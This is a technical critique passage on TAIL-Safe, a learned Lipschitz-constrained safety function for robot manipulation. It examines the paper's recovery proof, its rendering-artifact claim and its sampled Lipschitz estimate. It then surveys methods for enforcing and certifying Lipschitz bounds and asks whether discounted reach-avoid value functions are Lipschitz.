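A comparison with another learned safety function supports the same point more strongly. The researchers trained a barrier-style classifier with the same Lipschitz architecture on labels for individual steps, without the recursion, the energy shaping or WeightNet. It separated safe from unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.987, which is the chance that a random safe input scores above a random unsafe one. But 97.4% of its gradients in the unsafe region were close to zero, and recovery succeeded only 6.9% of the time. With TAIL-Safe's Q, 1.1% of the gradients there were close to zero, and recovery succeeded 100% of the time.

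The recovery figures need some caution because Ahmed and Begum do not explain how the "oracle Q" used to judge recovery differs from the Q under test. An action counted as recovered if the oracle scored it above zero. If the two are the same function, TAIL-Safe's 100% is partly a result of how recovery was measured, because its controller raises that function's score until it reaches zero. The flat gradients of the barrier classifier do not depend on the oracle, and they are enough to show that a capped network can classify well and still be useless for recovery.

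### The gap in Proposition 1

Ahmed and Begum support the recovery controller with Proposition 1, which states that each step has length η and that the score rises by at least η·c, for some positive c, whenever the gradient is not zero. The first part is true by construction. The second uses the previous section's inequality for functions with a Lipschitz gradient, which bounds the error in the gain predicted from the slope by (L/2)·η².

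*Convex Optimization* (2014) proves that inequality, with L as the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. After a distance t along the step, the gradient has changed by at most L·t, and adding up these changes over a step of length η gives at most (L/2)·η².

Proposition 1 assumes only that Q has Lipschitz constant L, which gives a much weaker result. The true change and the predicted change each lie between −Lη and +Lη, so they can differ by up to 2Lη. For L = 2.5 and η = 0.05, the error can reach 0.25, but the proof allows only 0.003. A single step can raise the score by at most 0.125, so with an error that large, no gain is guaranteed.

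The proof can be repaired in part. With the setting used in TAIL-Safe, the slope of the Softplus function changes at a rate of at most 1.25, so the gradient of the whole network does have some Lipschitz constant M. With M in place of L, the inequality holds and the guaranteed gain from one step is

η·‖∇Q‖ − (M/2)·η²

TAIL-Safe does not compute M. A second gap is that the proposition is stated for every nonzero gradient, but its proof covers only steps small enough for that gradient. The formula guarantees a gain only if ‖∇Q‖ is larger than Mη/2. Even if M were 2.5, a step of 0.05 would be sure to help only where the gradient norm is above 0.0625.

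An ordinary gradient step avoids the second gap because it gets shorter as the gradient shrinks. A lemma in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) shows that multiplying the gradient by a fixed number below 2/M always gives a step that improves the function. TAIL-Safe instead rescales every step to a length of 0.05, so the step may overshoot the maximum where the slope is gentle.

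The practical damage is probably limited, because the controller recomputes the score after every step and few of the measured gradients were close to zero. But the case for recovery depends on those measurements, not on the proposition. Ahmed and Begum repeat the confusion between the two constants on their project page, where they write that a measured Lipschitz constant below 2.5 makes the recovery step well-posed.

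### The claim about rendering artifacts

In an appendix on the live twin, Ahmed and Begum reason that Q is Lipschitz continuous with an "empirical constant" of 2.31. Small rendering artifacts, such as leftover highlights or an object drawn less than about 5 mm from its true place, therefore change the safety score by a bounded amount. They conclude that such artifacts "cannot cause sudden flips of the safety classification".

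The conclusion follows if three premises hold:

1. The constant is a true upper bound on how steeply Q can change.
2. The artifact makes only a small change in the input to Q, measured in the norm and units that belong to the constant.
3. The score is farther from zero than the constant multiplied by that change.

On the first premise, 2.31 is a sampled estimate, the largest ratio found in 10,000 random tests, so the true constant may be higher.

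The second premise is where the appeal to 5 mm runs into trouble. The obvious calculation is

2.31 × 0.005 ≈ 0.012

which would be harmless to a score of 0.29. It treats the drift as a change of 0.005 in a single input to Q, measured in metres, and assumes that the other inputs, including all 128 visual features, stay fixed. But the position of the object is not among the 157 inputs. When the twin draws a candy 5 mm out of place, the error reaches Q only through the visual features, the very numbers that the calculation holds constant.

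The units are wrong too. One of Ahmed and Begum's plots shows how Q changes as the action moves up to 10 cm along each of two axes. The score falls from 0.29 at the centre to −0.90 at a point inside that square. That point is at most 14.1 cm from the centre, so the average slope between the two is at least 1.19 / 0.141, or roughly 8.4 per metre, and 2.31 cannot be a bound per metre. The researchers scaled translations to run from −1 to 1 when training the policy, and the constant presumably refers to similar scaled units. At 8.4 per metre, a 5 mm change in the action would move the score by 0.042.

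The effect of an artifact depends on how far it moves the visual features. With a Lipschitz constant of 2.31, a score of 0.29 has a certified radius of about 0.126. A change of 0.011 in each of the 128 features has about that Euclidean length. A highlight or a 5 mm shift might cause a much smaller change, or a larger one. The Lipschitz constraint does not limit this change, because it applies to Q and not to the encoder that produces the features.

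A companion paper by the same group, *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026), makes a similar assumption. It treats both the safety function and the recognizability score as Lipschitz in the robot's pose, although the recognizability score also passes through a policy's encoder and the paper gives no bound for it.

One could answer the question directly by rendering the same scene twice, the second time with an object shifted by 5 mm or an added highlight, and comparing the two values of Q. Ahmed and Begum report no test that varies the rendering and measures Q. Their 10,000 random tests changed the inputs to Q directly, bypassing the renderer and the encoder. The trials on the real arm must have included some artifacts, but nobody measured their size or their effect on the score.

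TAIL-Safe also does nothing to ensure that the third premise holds. It accepts any action that scores zero or more, with no margin for error. Scores near zero are common under the recovery controller because it stops at the first action whose score reaches zero. The previous action scored below zero and was at most 0.05 away, so with L = 2.5 the accepted action scores less than 0.125 and its certified radius is less than 0.05. The monitor's verdicts are therefore least protected just after it has intervened. Requiring a score of at least Lδ would help, but only with a known bound δ on the error in the features.

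### The wording of the guarantee and the limits of the twin

The preprint and the published paper contain the same artifact claim, proof of Proposition 1 and main results. Both describe the safe set as the region from which the policy "empirically succeeds", and say that this depends on the accuracy of Q and on conditions like those in training. In the abstracts on the proceedings website and in the conference programme, Ahmed and Begum instead write that the policy is "guaranteed" to succeed from the safe set, and they call the set control invariant, meaning that suitable actions can keep the system in it forever. The evidence supports only the more cautious description in the preprint and the published paper.

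Ahmed and Begum tested only rigid objects on a tabletop and policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. Q does not adapt after training. When an object lies more than 5 cm or 30° from its usual position, the encoder produces features unlike any in the training data, and they found the predictions unreliable. Their claim on the project page that the protected policy always completed the task is similarly limited to "recoverable" episodes.

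Tracking errors can also be much larger than the rendering artifacts in the claim. Segmentation, the step that picks out an object's pixels, failed in fewer than 2% of frames in this simple setting, but a tracker that followed a neighbouring candy instead of the target would place the target centimetres from its true position.

Another weakness of the twin is that it models how the arm moves but not the forces of contact. The researchers report that it predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures they saw in reality. Because Q learned from outcomes in the twin, it can return a steady positive score for a grasp that slips only on the real arm, even if every render is perfect.

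## How a Lipschitz constraint is enforced and checked

TAIL-Safe's network for Q is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. Between layers, an activation function such as ReLU or Softplus acts on every entry. The product of these steps' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, so most methods cap each step's constant separately.

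Adding a bias shifts every input by the same amount, so the differences between inputs don't change. Multiplying by a matrix can lengthen those differences. The largest factor by which a matrix multiplies the Euclidean length of any vector is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. For example, the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1) doubles the vector (1, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2.

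ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two outputs never lie farther apart than the two inputs did, as Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) prove in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. The inputs 3 and −1, for instance, are 4 apart and their outputs are 3 apart. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx))

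Its slope is 1 / (1 + e^(−βx)), which lies between 0 and 1 for any positive β. Both functions therefore have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and do not increase the product. Some other common activation functions do, such as GELU, whose maximum slope is about 1.13. Three GELUs in a chain raise the bound by 44%. Luo found wrong constants in the literature for several common activation functions and gave corrected ones with proofs.

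With ReLU or Softplus, the bound for the network is simply the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices.

### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for training image generators against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Limiting the second network's Lipschitz constant made the training more stable.

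Computing all the singular values of every matrix at every training update would be slow. The method uses power iteration instead:

1. Pick a random vector u for the matrix W, and keep it from one training update to the next.
2. Compute v = Wᵀu and rescale v to length 1.
3. Compute u = Wv and rescale u to length 1.
4. Take σ = uᵀWv as the estimate of the spectral norm.
5. Use W/σ in the network, update W by gradient descent, and return to step 2.

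Each pass turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. Miyato and colleagues found that one pass per update was enough for their purpose, because W changes little between updates.

For W = diag(2, 1) and a starting vector with two equal entries, the first pass gives σ = 1.844 and the second gives 1.988. The estimate approaches 2 from below because σ is the factor by which W stretches one vector, and W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm. Dividing W by 1.844 leaves a matrix with a norm of 1.085. For four such layers, the product of the norms is 1.38, but the program reports 1.

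In practice the error is usually smaller. Miyato and colleagues tracked the true norms of seven layers during training, and most stayed within 0.05 of the target, though two were off by more than 0.1 early on. An excess of 0.05 in each of four layers would still raise the bound from 1 to 1.22. Spectral normalization with power iteration therefore keeps the constant near its target but does not guarantee a bound.

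Convolutional layers slide one small set of weights across an image. Miyato and colleagues flattened those weights into a matrix and normalized the matrix. They note that the layer's true norm also depends on the stride and padding, so it can differ from the matrix's norm by a constant factor.

A Lipschitz bound can be proved once training has finished. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, then computes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Frobenius norm is never below the spectral norm. Since each replacement squares the spectral norm, taking one square root per replacement gives an upper bound for the original matrix. For diag(2, 1), the successive bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001.

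They wrote the procedure in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs, and ran it on a network that classifies handwritten digits. It certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, two images fewer than the 95.76% certified by an unproved method based on power iteration. The proved calculation took 20 minutes for a network with 12 hidden layers and some hours for one that classifies colour photographs, but it only has to run once per network.

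The same work shows why the code needs checking as well as the mathematics. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary, fragile network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which barely changes the network's function. A bug in the original certification program by Leino and colleagues then produced tiny Lipschitz constants, so the program reported that the network was correct and robust at a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of test images. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that radius that fooled the network on 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

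Rounding can also make a Lipschitz certificate false, though this is a smaller problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network on a real computer is not a Lipschitz function, because two almost identical inputs can round to outputs that are a fixed step apart. Murray found false certificates only at radii up to about two millionths with 32-bit numbers and up to 0.009 with 16-bit numbers. A search of three normally trained networks at commonly used radii found no false certificates. It did find some after Murray planted biases of a million or more in the networks, which don't change the Lipschitz bound but make the rounding errors enormous. Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate a safety function's certified radius of 0.1 unless someone has tampered with its weights.

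### Row-wise normalization for the maximum norm

Under the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix can be computed without iteration, by adding up the absolute values of the entries in each row and taking the largest sum. For the row (3, 4) it is 7, as already found for 3x₁ + 4x₂. Scaling down each row whose sum exceeds the cap until its sum equals the cap enforces the cap exactly, apart from rounding. This method does prove a bound for each layer, and the product of these bounds holds for the whole network.

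A cap on the Lipschitz constant is stricter in the maximum norm than in the Euclidean norm. The largest entry of a change is never greater than its Euclidean length, so a score with a constant of 2.5 in the maximum norm has a constant of at most 2.5 in the Euclidean norm. But with n inputs, the maximum-norm constant can be up to √n times the Euclidean one. TAIL-Safe's Q has 157 inputs, so a Euclidean constant of 2.5 allows a maximum-norm constant of up to 31. An error of 0.01 in every input could change the score by up to 0.31.

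Ahmed and Begum use spectral normalization for Q and row-wise normalization for WeightNet, which sets the weights of the three momentary scores. Row-wise normalization limits how fast the weights change. This does not by itself limit how fast the combined score h changes, because h multiplies the weights by the three scores, which also vary. The Lipschitz bound on Q does not depend on WeightNet's normalization either, because Q is a separate network trained on values of h.

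Weight normalization, an older method with a similar name, rescales each row to a Euclidean length of 1, but this does not cap the spectral norm at 1. For example, a matrix with two identical rows (1, 0) turns the vector (1, 0) into (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long. Miyato and colleagues show that the squared singular values of a matrix normalized this way add up to its number of rows. A layer with 512 rows could therefore have a spectral norm of up to 22.6, which is a valid bound but too large to be useful.

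### Layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Another approach is to build layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 whatever parameter values training produces. Many of these layers use orthogonal matrices, which don't change the length of vectors, so all their singular values equal 1.

Training can adjust unconstrained numbers, which a fixed formula then converts into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, the unconstrained number can be an angle θ, and the formula gives the matrix for a rotation by θ. In higher dimensions, the formula subtracts the transpose of an unconstrained matrix from the matrix itself and takes the matrix exponential of the difference. The result is always orthogonal.

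A second formula, Björck iteration, starts from a matrix with a norm of at most 1 and raises its singular values step by step:

s → s · (3 − s²) / 2

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. No singular value can exceed 1, so stopping early reduces precision but does not break the bound. This holds only if the starting matrix has a norm of at most 1, which dividing by a power-iteration estimate does not ensure.

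A layer can also keep its spectral norm at or below 1 without being exactly orthogonal. The almost-orthogonal (AOL) layer does this without iteration. It sums the absolute values in each row of MᵀM and divides each column of M by the square root of the matching sum. For a matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, so the columns become (0.71, 0) and (0.58, 0.58), and the new matrix has a spectral norm of exactly 1.

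All these constructions guarantee a Lipschitz bound, up to rounding error. Brau and colleagues explain that a training penalty for departing from orthogonality does not guarantee one on its own, because the penalty competes with the main training objective and the weights end up only approximately orthogonal.

Ludwig and Campen (2026), in *Strictly Conservative Neural Distance Fields*, train networks to give the distance to a 3D shape, for uses such as collision avoidance, and use a proved Lipschitz constant to guarantee that the networks never overestimate it. Because they cannot check every point in space, they cover the shape with balls and check only the centres. If a 1-Lipschitz function is at most −r at the centre of each ball of radius r, it cannot exceed the true distance anywhere. For the round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, a 1-Lipschitz network that returns −0.5 m or less at the centre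 returns at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 m at a point 2 m from the centre, which is the true distance to the edge.

The ball condition prevents overestimates of distance that the Lipschitz cap alone allows. An earlier method with 1-Lipschitz layers but no such check overestimated the distance at 3.25% of test points on average, and at 18.3% for the worst shape. With the check, Ludwig and Campen found none. However, they had the exact geometry of each shape, and nobody has that for the set of states from which a bag of sweets will spill.

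### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the training objective. At a set of sample points, it penalises the difference between the length of the gradient and a target, usually 1:

penalty = average of (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)²

The best-known gradient penalty, also from research on image generators, is applied at points sampled on lines between real and generated images. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues use a gradient penalty for their latent control barrier function.

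The penalty does not prove a bound, because it constrains the slope only at the sample points. For example, f(x) = x − cos(2πx) has slope 1 + 2π·sin(2πx). The slope is exactly 1 at every whole number, so samples taken there give a penalty of zero. A quarter of the way from one whole number to the next, the slope is about 7.3. Denser samples make such a case less likely, but in 157 dimensions no practical number of samples comes close to filling the space.

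Miyato and colleagues similarly object that the penalty depends on where the training data lie, and that region can move as training proceeds. They observed that a high learning rate could destabilise training with the penalty. For a safety function, the penalty is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data, which a rendering artifact may produce.

One advantage of a gradient penalty is that it pushes slopes up as well as down. Spectral normalization only caps them, so a flat function satisfies it. TAIL-Safe's Q stayed nearly flat under the Lipschitz constraint until energy shaping steepened it.

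### How large certified networks have become

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier networks with proved Lipschitz constants had at most 32 million parameters and often fitted even small image datasets poorly. Its networks reach two billion parameters. The method keeps the weight matrices orthogonal by making each training update a small rotation. It approximates this rotation to reduce computation and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

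| Photographs | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 0.14 | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best earlier figures that Hu and colleagues list are 78.3% for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14, from a network published in 2025, and 14.2% for ImageNet at a radius of 1. The gain on ImageNet at the smaller radius is less impressive. A 2025 network with 86 million parameters had reached 40.7% using artificially generated training images. The new network reached 41.2% without such images, but needed two billion parameters.

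These radii are much smaller than the change that glare on a camera lens would make to an image. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 values, so a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over them moves each by about two thirds of a brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels.

More training data improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5 percentage points. They also report that nobody has certified a transformer, the design behind most large language models, at comparable radii. The attention step in a standard transformer multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow.

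A network like Q, which takes 157 numbers as input rather than an image, is small enough that we can prove a Lipschitz constant for it. Such proofs have been practical for networks of this kind for years.

### Why product bounds are loose

Let the first layer be W₁ = diag(2, 1) and the second W₂ = (0, 1). The spectral norms are 2 and 1, so the product bound is 2. As in the earlier encoder example, the second layer multiplies by zero the coordinate that the first one doubles, so the true constant is only 1. If the bound were too high by a factor of 2 for each of ten such pairs in a deep network, it would be 1,024 times too high overall.

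Spectral normalization lowers the product bound but does not make it tight. It turns W₁ into diag(1, 0.5), which gives a bound of 1, but the true constant is 0.5, so the network is only half as steep as the constraint allows. If W₁ were orthogonal, it would stretch every direction equally, so it could not shrink the direction that W₂ stretches most. The product bound can therefore be tight when the weight matrices are orthogonal or nearly so, which is why such matrices are often used in certified networks.

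Activation functions can also make a network's true Lipschitz constant smaller than the product bound. For example, a network can compute |x| with two ReLU units, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer's weights are 1 and −1 and the second layer's are 1 and 1, so each layer has a spectral norm of √2 and the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1 because the two units are never active together, which the product bound doesn't account for.

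### What the cap costs

The absolute value also shows how capping layer norms can limit what a network can represent. Scaling both layers of that network down to a norm of 1 divides its output by 2, so it computes |x|/2. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that no plain chain of ReLU layers with capped norms, however deep, can represent the absolute value at full slope.

Other designs can. GroupSort, an activation function that sorts its inputs within small groups, only changes their order and so preserves the length of the vector. If the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and a second layer that subtracts the other from it and divides by √2 returns exactly |x|. A residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input, also works:

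x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|

This function is a peak with a slope of 1 on both sides. TAIL-Safe's energy shaping requires this kind of peak around each successful action, but Ahmed and Begum describe its network as a plain chain of layers with Softplus in place of ReLU. A residual design like Ludwig and Campen's might fit the peaks better under the same Lipschitz bound.

The level of the cap also determines how close a successful and a failed ending can be while Q still fits both. With training targets of +1 and −1, they must be at least 1.33 apart under a cap of 1.5, and at least 0.67 apart under a cap of 3.0. This agrees with the underfitting that Ahmed and Begum report for caps below 2.0. They say the oscillation occurs above 3.0, but the caps they list are 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, so they describe no run that could show it.

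### Tighter upper bounds

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is impractical for most networks. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any fixed combination the network is linear, so its slope is easy to compute. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among all combinations that can occur, and a single layer of 512 units allows up to 2⁵¹² of them. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so the computing time of every known method grows rapidly with network size. Brau and colleagues note that proving or refuting the robustness of a ReLU network at a single input is also NP-complete.

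Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, gives a compromise between the exact Lipschitz constant and the product bound. LipSDP, the best-known method, uses the fact that when the input to a ReLU or Softplus unit changes, the output never changes in the opposite direction or by a larger amount.

The absolute-value network shows how this works. Suppose that x changes by t, and that the outputs of the two units change by p and q. Their inputs change by t and −t, so

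p · (t − p) ≥ 0 and q · (−t − q) ≥ 0

The network's output changes by p + q. Adding twice each of these non-negative terms to (p + q)² can only increase it, and the sum simplifies:

(p + q)² ≤ (p + q)² + 2p(t − p) + 2q(−t − q) = t² − (t − p + q)²

The right-hand side is at most t², so the output never changes by more than the input does. This proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is the true value, whereas the product bound was 2.

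For a larger network, LipSDP gives each unit's inequality its own non-negative weight, and a solver searches for the weights that prove the smallest constant. Any valid weights prove an upper bound, even if they are not the best. The matrix in the problem has a row for every hidden unit, so the amount of computation grows steeply with network size. Successors such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* reduce the computation by processing the network one layer at a time. The residual layer in Ludwig and Campen's distance networks, which is 1-Lipschitz by construction, is based on the same mathematics.

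A Lipschitz bound that only has to hold near one input, called a local constant, can be lower still. If x lies between 1 and 1.2, the unit ReLU(−x) outputs zero throughout the interval, so we can delete it before multiplying the weights. The remaining weights are both 1, so their product is also 1. A Softplus unit's output never reaches exactly zero, but with TAIL-Safe's β of 5, its slope on this interval is below 0.007.

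A local bound holds only inside the region it was computed for, so it cannot certify a radius that extends outside that region. It also has to be recomputed as the robot moves. TAIL-Safe makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, and a local bound would require a new analysis of the network each time. A global constant requires one division per decision.

### What a sampled estimate can show

The simplest check on a Lipschitz constant is to change some inputs slightly and record the largest ratio of output change to input change. Every ratio is a lower bound on the true constant, because the constant is the largest ratio over all pairs of inputs. Sampling can therefore show that a claimed bound is too low, but it cannot prove that the bound holds for all inputs.

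TAIL-Safe's figure of 2.31 is such an estimate. Ahmed and Begum perturbed their 10,000 random state-action pairs by vectors of length 0.0001 to 0.1. The result shows only that the true constant is at least 2.31, although they write that it confirms their bound of 2.5.

The directions of the changes affect how close this kind of test gets to the true constant. For a small change, the ratio is the length of the gradient multiplied by the share of the change that points along it. In n dimensions, that share averages about √(2/(πn)) for a random direction. With 157 inputs the average is 0.064, so a typical random change gives a ratio of only about 6% of the gradient's length. The largest ratio from 10,000 random directions would still be only about 30% of it. A linear function with a gradient of length 5, twice the claimed limit, would therefore pass the test easily, with an average ratio of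 0.32 and a largest ratio of about 1.5.

The paper does not state how the directions were drawn, but its figures suggest they were probably not uniformly random. The average over the 10,000 samples was 0.87. If random directions capture an average of 6.4% of the gradient's length, the average gradient would have a length of nearly 14, more than five times the claimed bound. Changing only the eight numbers that describe the action would raise the average share to 29%, but the average gradient length would still be about 3, which is above the bound.

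The figures make more sense if Ahmed and Begum measured the length of the gradient itself, because the average of 0.87 is close to the average gradient of 0.802 that they report elsewhere for the finished system. The main text states the bound for the gradient with respect to the action. If they measured that gradient, the test left out the 149 inputs that describe the state, including the 128 visual features through which every rendering artifact reaches Q. The figure of 2.31 would then be irrelevant to artifacts.

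### Where the 2.5 comes from

Ahmed and Begum describe four layers, each with a target spectral norm of 1, and Softplus activations, which have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product of these constants is 1, so the described architecture implies a bound of 1, not 2.5. The sampled ratio of 2.31 cannot confirm the bound of 2.5, but it exceeds 1, so either the description is incomplete or the normalization is inexact.

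Several explanations are possible:

- The network may multiply its output by a fixed factor of 2.5.
- The target norm per layer may really have been 1.26, since 1.26 multiplied by itself four times is about 2.5.
- The inputs may pass through a rescaling step before the first layer, in which case the constant depends on whether one measures changes before or after that step.
- Power iteration may have underestimated the norms. To reach 2.31 this way, the four layers would need true norms averaging about 1.23, a much larger error than Miyato and colleagues usually saw.

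The paper does not describe any rescaling, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. The sweep from 1.5 to 3.0 must also have used a similar adjustment, because a target norm of 1 in every layer allows only one value of the cap. Every certified radius depends on which explanation is right. A score of 0.29 gives a radius of 0.29 if the constant is 1, 0.116 if it is 2.5, and smaller still if power iteration left the true constant higher.

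Anyone with the trained weights could replace the sampled estimate with a proved bound. Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the norm of each of the four matrices, and multiplying these bounds and any scaling factors gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of Q. That bound would cover all 157 inputs, including the visual features. Murray runs the iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with a proved limit on the rounding error, which is far faster than using exact fractions, as Tobler and colleagues did. If the product were well above 2.5, a semidefinite program could show how much of the excess came from the looseness of the product bound.

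## Whether the true safety value is Lipschitz

A Lipschitz cap limits how steeply a learned score can change. If the true safety value changes more steeply than the cap allows, no network under the cap can match it everywhere. The mismatch may be worst at the edge of the safe set, where the filter's decision changes.

A value function can be much steeper than the constraint function used to define it, because small differences between starting states can grow over time. Two balls that start a millimetre apart on either side of a ridge roll into different valleys, even if the ground is smooth.

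### Discounting and the growth of small differences

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, study robots that have to reach a target without failing on the way. A reward function r is positive inside the target, and a constraint function c is positive wherever the robot has not failed. If x_t is the state after t steps, a run that stops at step t scores

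min{ γᵗ · r(x_t), the smallest γᵏ · c(x_k) for k from 0 to t }

The reach-avoid value V(x) is the best score that the controller, which is free to choose t, can guarantee from x against the worst disturbance. For every γ between 0 and 1, V(x) is positive exactly when the robot can reach the target safely.

Let L_r, L_c and L_f be the Lipschitz constants of r, c and one step of the dynamics. By the theorem, if γ · L_f is below 1, then V has a Lipschitz constant of at most the larger of L_r and L_c.

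The proof takes two starting states a distance D apart and applies the same actions and disturbances to both. After t steps the two runs are at most L_fᵗ · D apart, so their rewards differ by at most L_r · L_fᵗ · D. Discounting multiplies this bound by γᵗ, giving L_r · (γL_f)ᵗ · D, which never exceeds L_r · D because γL_f is below 1. The same argument bounds the constraint terms, and taking a minimum cannot increase the largest difference. The best scores the controller can guarantee from the two starts therefore differ by at most D times the larger of L_r and the constraint's Lipschitz constant.

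With L_f = 1.01, for example, a gap of 0.1 can grow to 0.27 in 100 steps, but a γ of 0.99 reduces the gap's effect on the score to just under 0.1.

### A jump at a fixed point

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a system that has a single number as its state:

x′ = 1.01x + 0.01(u + d)

The controller picks u between −1 and 1, and the disturbance d lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is every x below −1, and the system fails when x is −2 or lower. Near these values, r is −(x + 1) and c is x + 2, so both slopes have magnitude 1.

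The controller does best to push left with u = −1, and the worst disturbance pushes back with d = 0.5. The state then follows x′ = 1.01x − 0.005. At x = 0.5 this gives 0.505 − 0.005 = 0.5, so the state never moves. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

x′ − 0.5 = 1.01 · (x − 0.5)

so any distance from that point grows by 1% per step. From 0.49 the state drifts left and enters the target after 504 steps. From 0.51 it drifts right and never arrives.

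Without discounting, the arrival time does not matter. Every start just below x = 0.5 has a value of about 0.5, which the controller achieves by stopping near x = −1.5, halfway between the edge of the target and failure. At x = 0.5 the reward stays at −1.5 forever, so the value is −1.5. The value therefore jumps by 2, even though the dynamics, the reward and the constraint are all continuous.

With discounting, the theorem applies for any γ below 1/1.01, or about 0.99009. The approximate values are:

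| Start | No discount | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.002 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The jump disappears because starts closer to 0.5 take longer to reach the target, and each extra step reduces their score. The last two rows are zero because the controller can postpone the stopping time indefinitely, which shrinks a negative reward towards zero. Only strictly positive values therefore count as success. A filter using this value that accepted scores of zero or more would pass every start from which the system can never reach the target.

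For γ between 0.99009 and 1, the value in this example is still continuous but no longer Lipschitz. With γ = 0.995, it is roughly proportional to the square root of the distance from 0.5. The value is 0.035 for a start 0.01 away and 0.0034 for a start 0.0001 away, so the average slope rises from 3.5 to 34, and it keeps growing as the start approaches 0.5.

### What a small discount factor costs

Discounting removes the jump by flattening the score near the boundary, which also shrinks the certified radius. The start at x = 0 is 0.5 from the boundary. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, its certified radius is 0.12 for γ = 0.99 and only 0.0004 for γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.95, a network with an error of 0.01 could easily get the sign of that start's score wrong.

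Li and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. With a small γ, numerical errors made the learned safe set too small, because runs that arrive late have scores near zero. With a large γ, the value could become discontinuous, which destabilised training. The training error fell quickly when γ satisfied the theorem's condition. They used 0.95 for a drone race and a simulated highway overtaking task. The runs they checked lasted at most 15 and 30 steps, after which a factor of 0.95 leaves 46% and 21% of the score. At TAIL-Safe's rate of twenty actions a second, a ten-second run has 200 steps, and the same factor would leave about 0.004%.

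The theorem can require a strong discount even for ordinary dynamics. For a drone described by its position and velocity and updated every 0.1 s, L_f is about 1.051 in the Euclidean norm, so the theorem needs a γ below 0.951. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two drones with slightly different velocities drift apart linearly rather than exponentially, so the value function is Lipschitz for any γ below 1, with a larger constant.

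Limiting the number of steps is an alternative to discounting. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) proves that its safety value over a fixed number of steps is Lipschitz if the dynamics, the constraint function and the function used at the last step are. But the Lipschitz constant can grow with the number of steps. In the one-dimensional example, a limit of 500 steps replaces the jump with a ramp of slope 145, which a network whose slope is capped at 2.5 still could not follow. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion for continuous-time systems. A global Lipschitz bound over an unlimited horizon needs a discount that outpaces the growth of the dynamics, and without one the paper proves only continuity.

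### When the value follows a fixed policy

TAIL-Safe's Q predicts what one policy will do, so the policy's sensitivity also matters. If a small change in the image greatly changes the policy's action, trajectories from two nearby states separate quickly, even if the arm itself moves smoothly.

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety*, extend the Lipschitz result to this case for a four-legged robot. Their value function also takes physical parameters such as payload and friction as inputs, and they show that a small error in those parameters changes the value by a bounded amount. Each step adds a change to the present state. If L is the Lipschitz constant of that change under the policy, they require

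γ · (1 + L) < 1

They conclude that the policy must not be too sensitive to the state or the physical parameters, so they penalise large weights in the policy network and clip them.

With TAIL-Safe's γ of 0.99, the theorem's condition allows the gap between two runs to grow by at most 1% per step, or about 22% per second. Runs that start 1 mm apart would be at most about 7.5 mm apart after ten seconds. Ahmed and Begum built the monitor because learned policies fail through "extreme sensitivity to initial conditions". If the policies are that sensitive, the condition probably fails for the controllers that TAIL-Safe is meant to protect.

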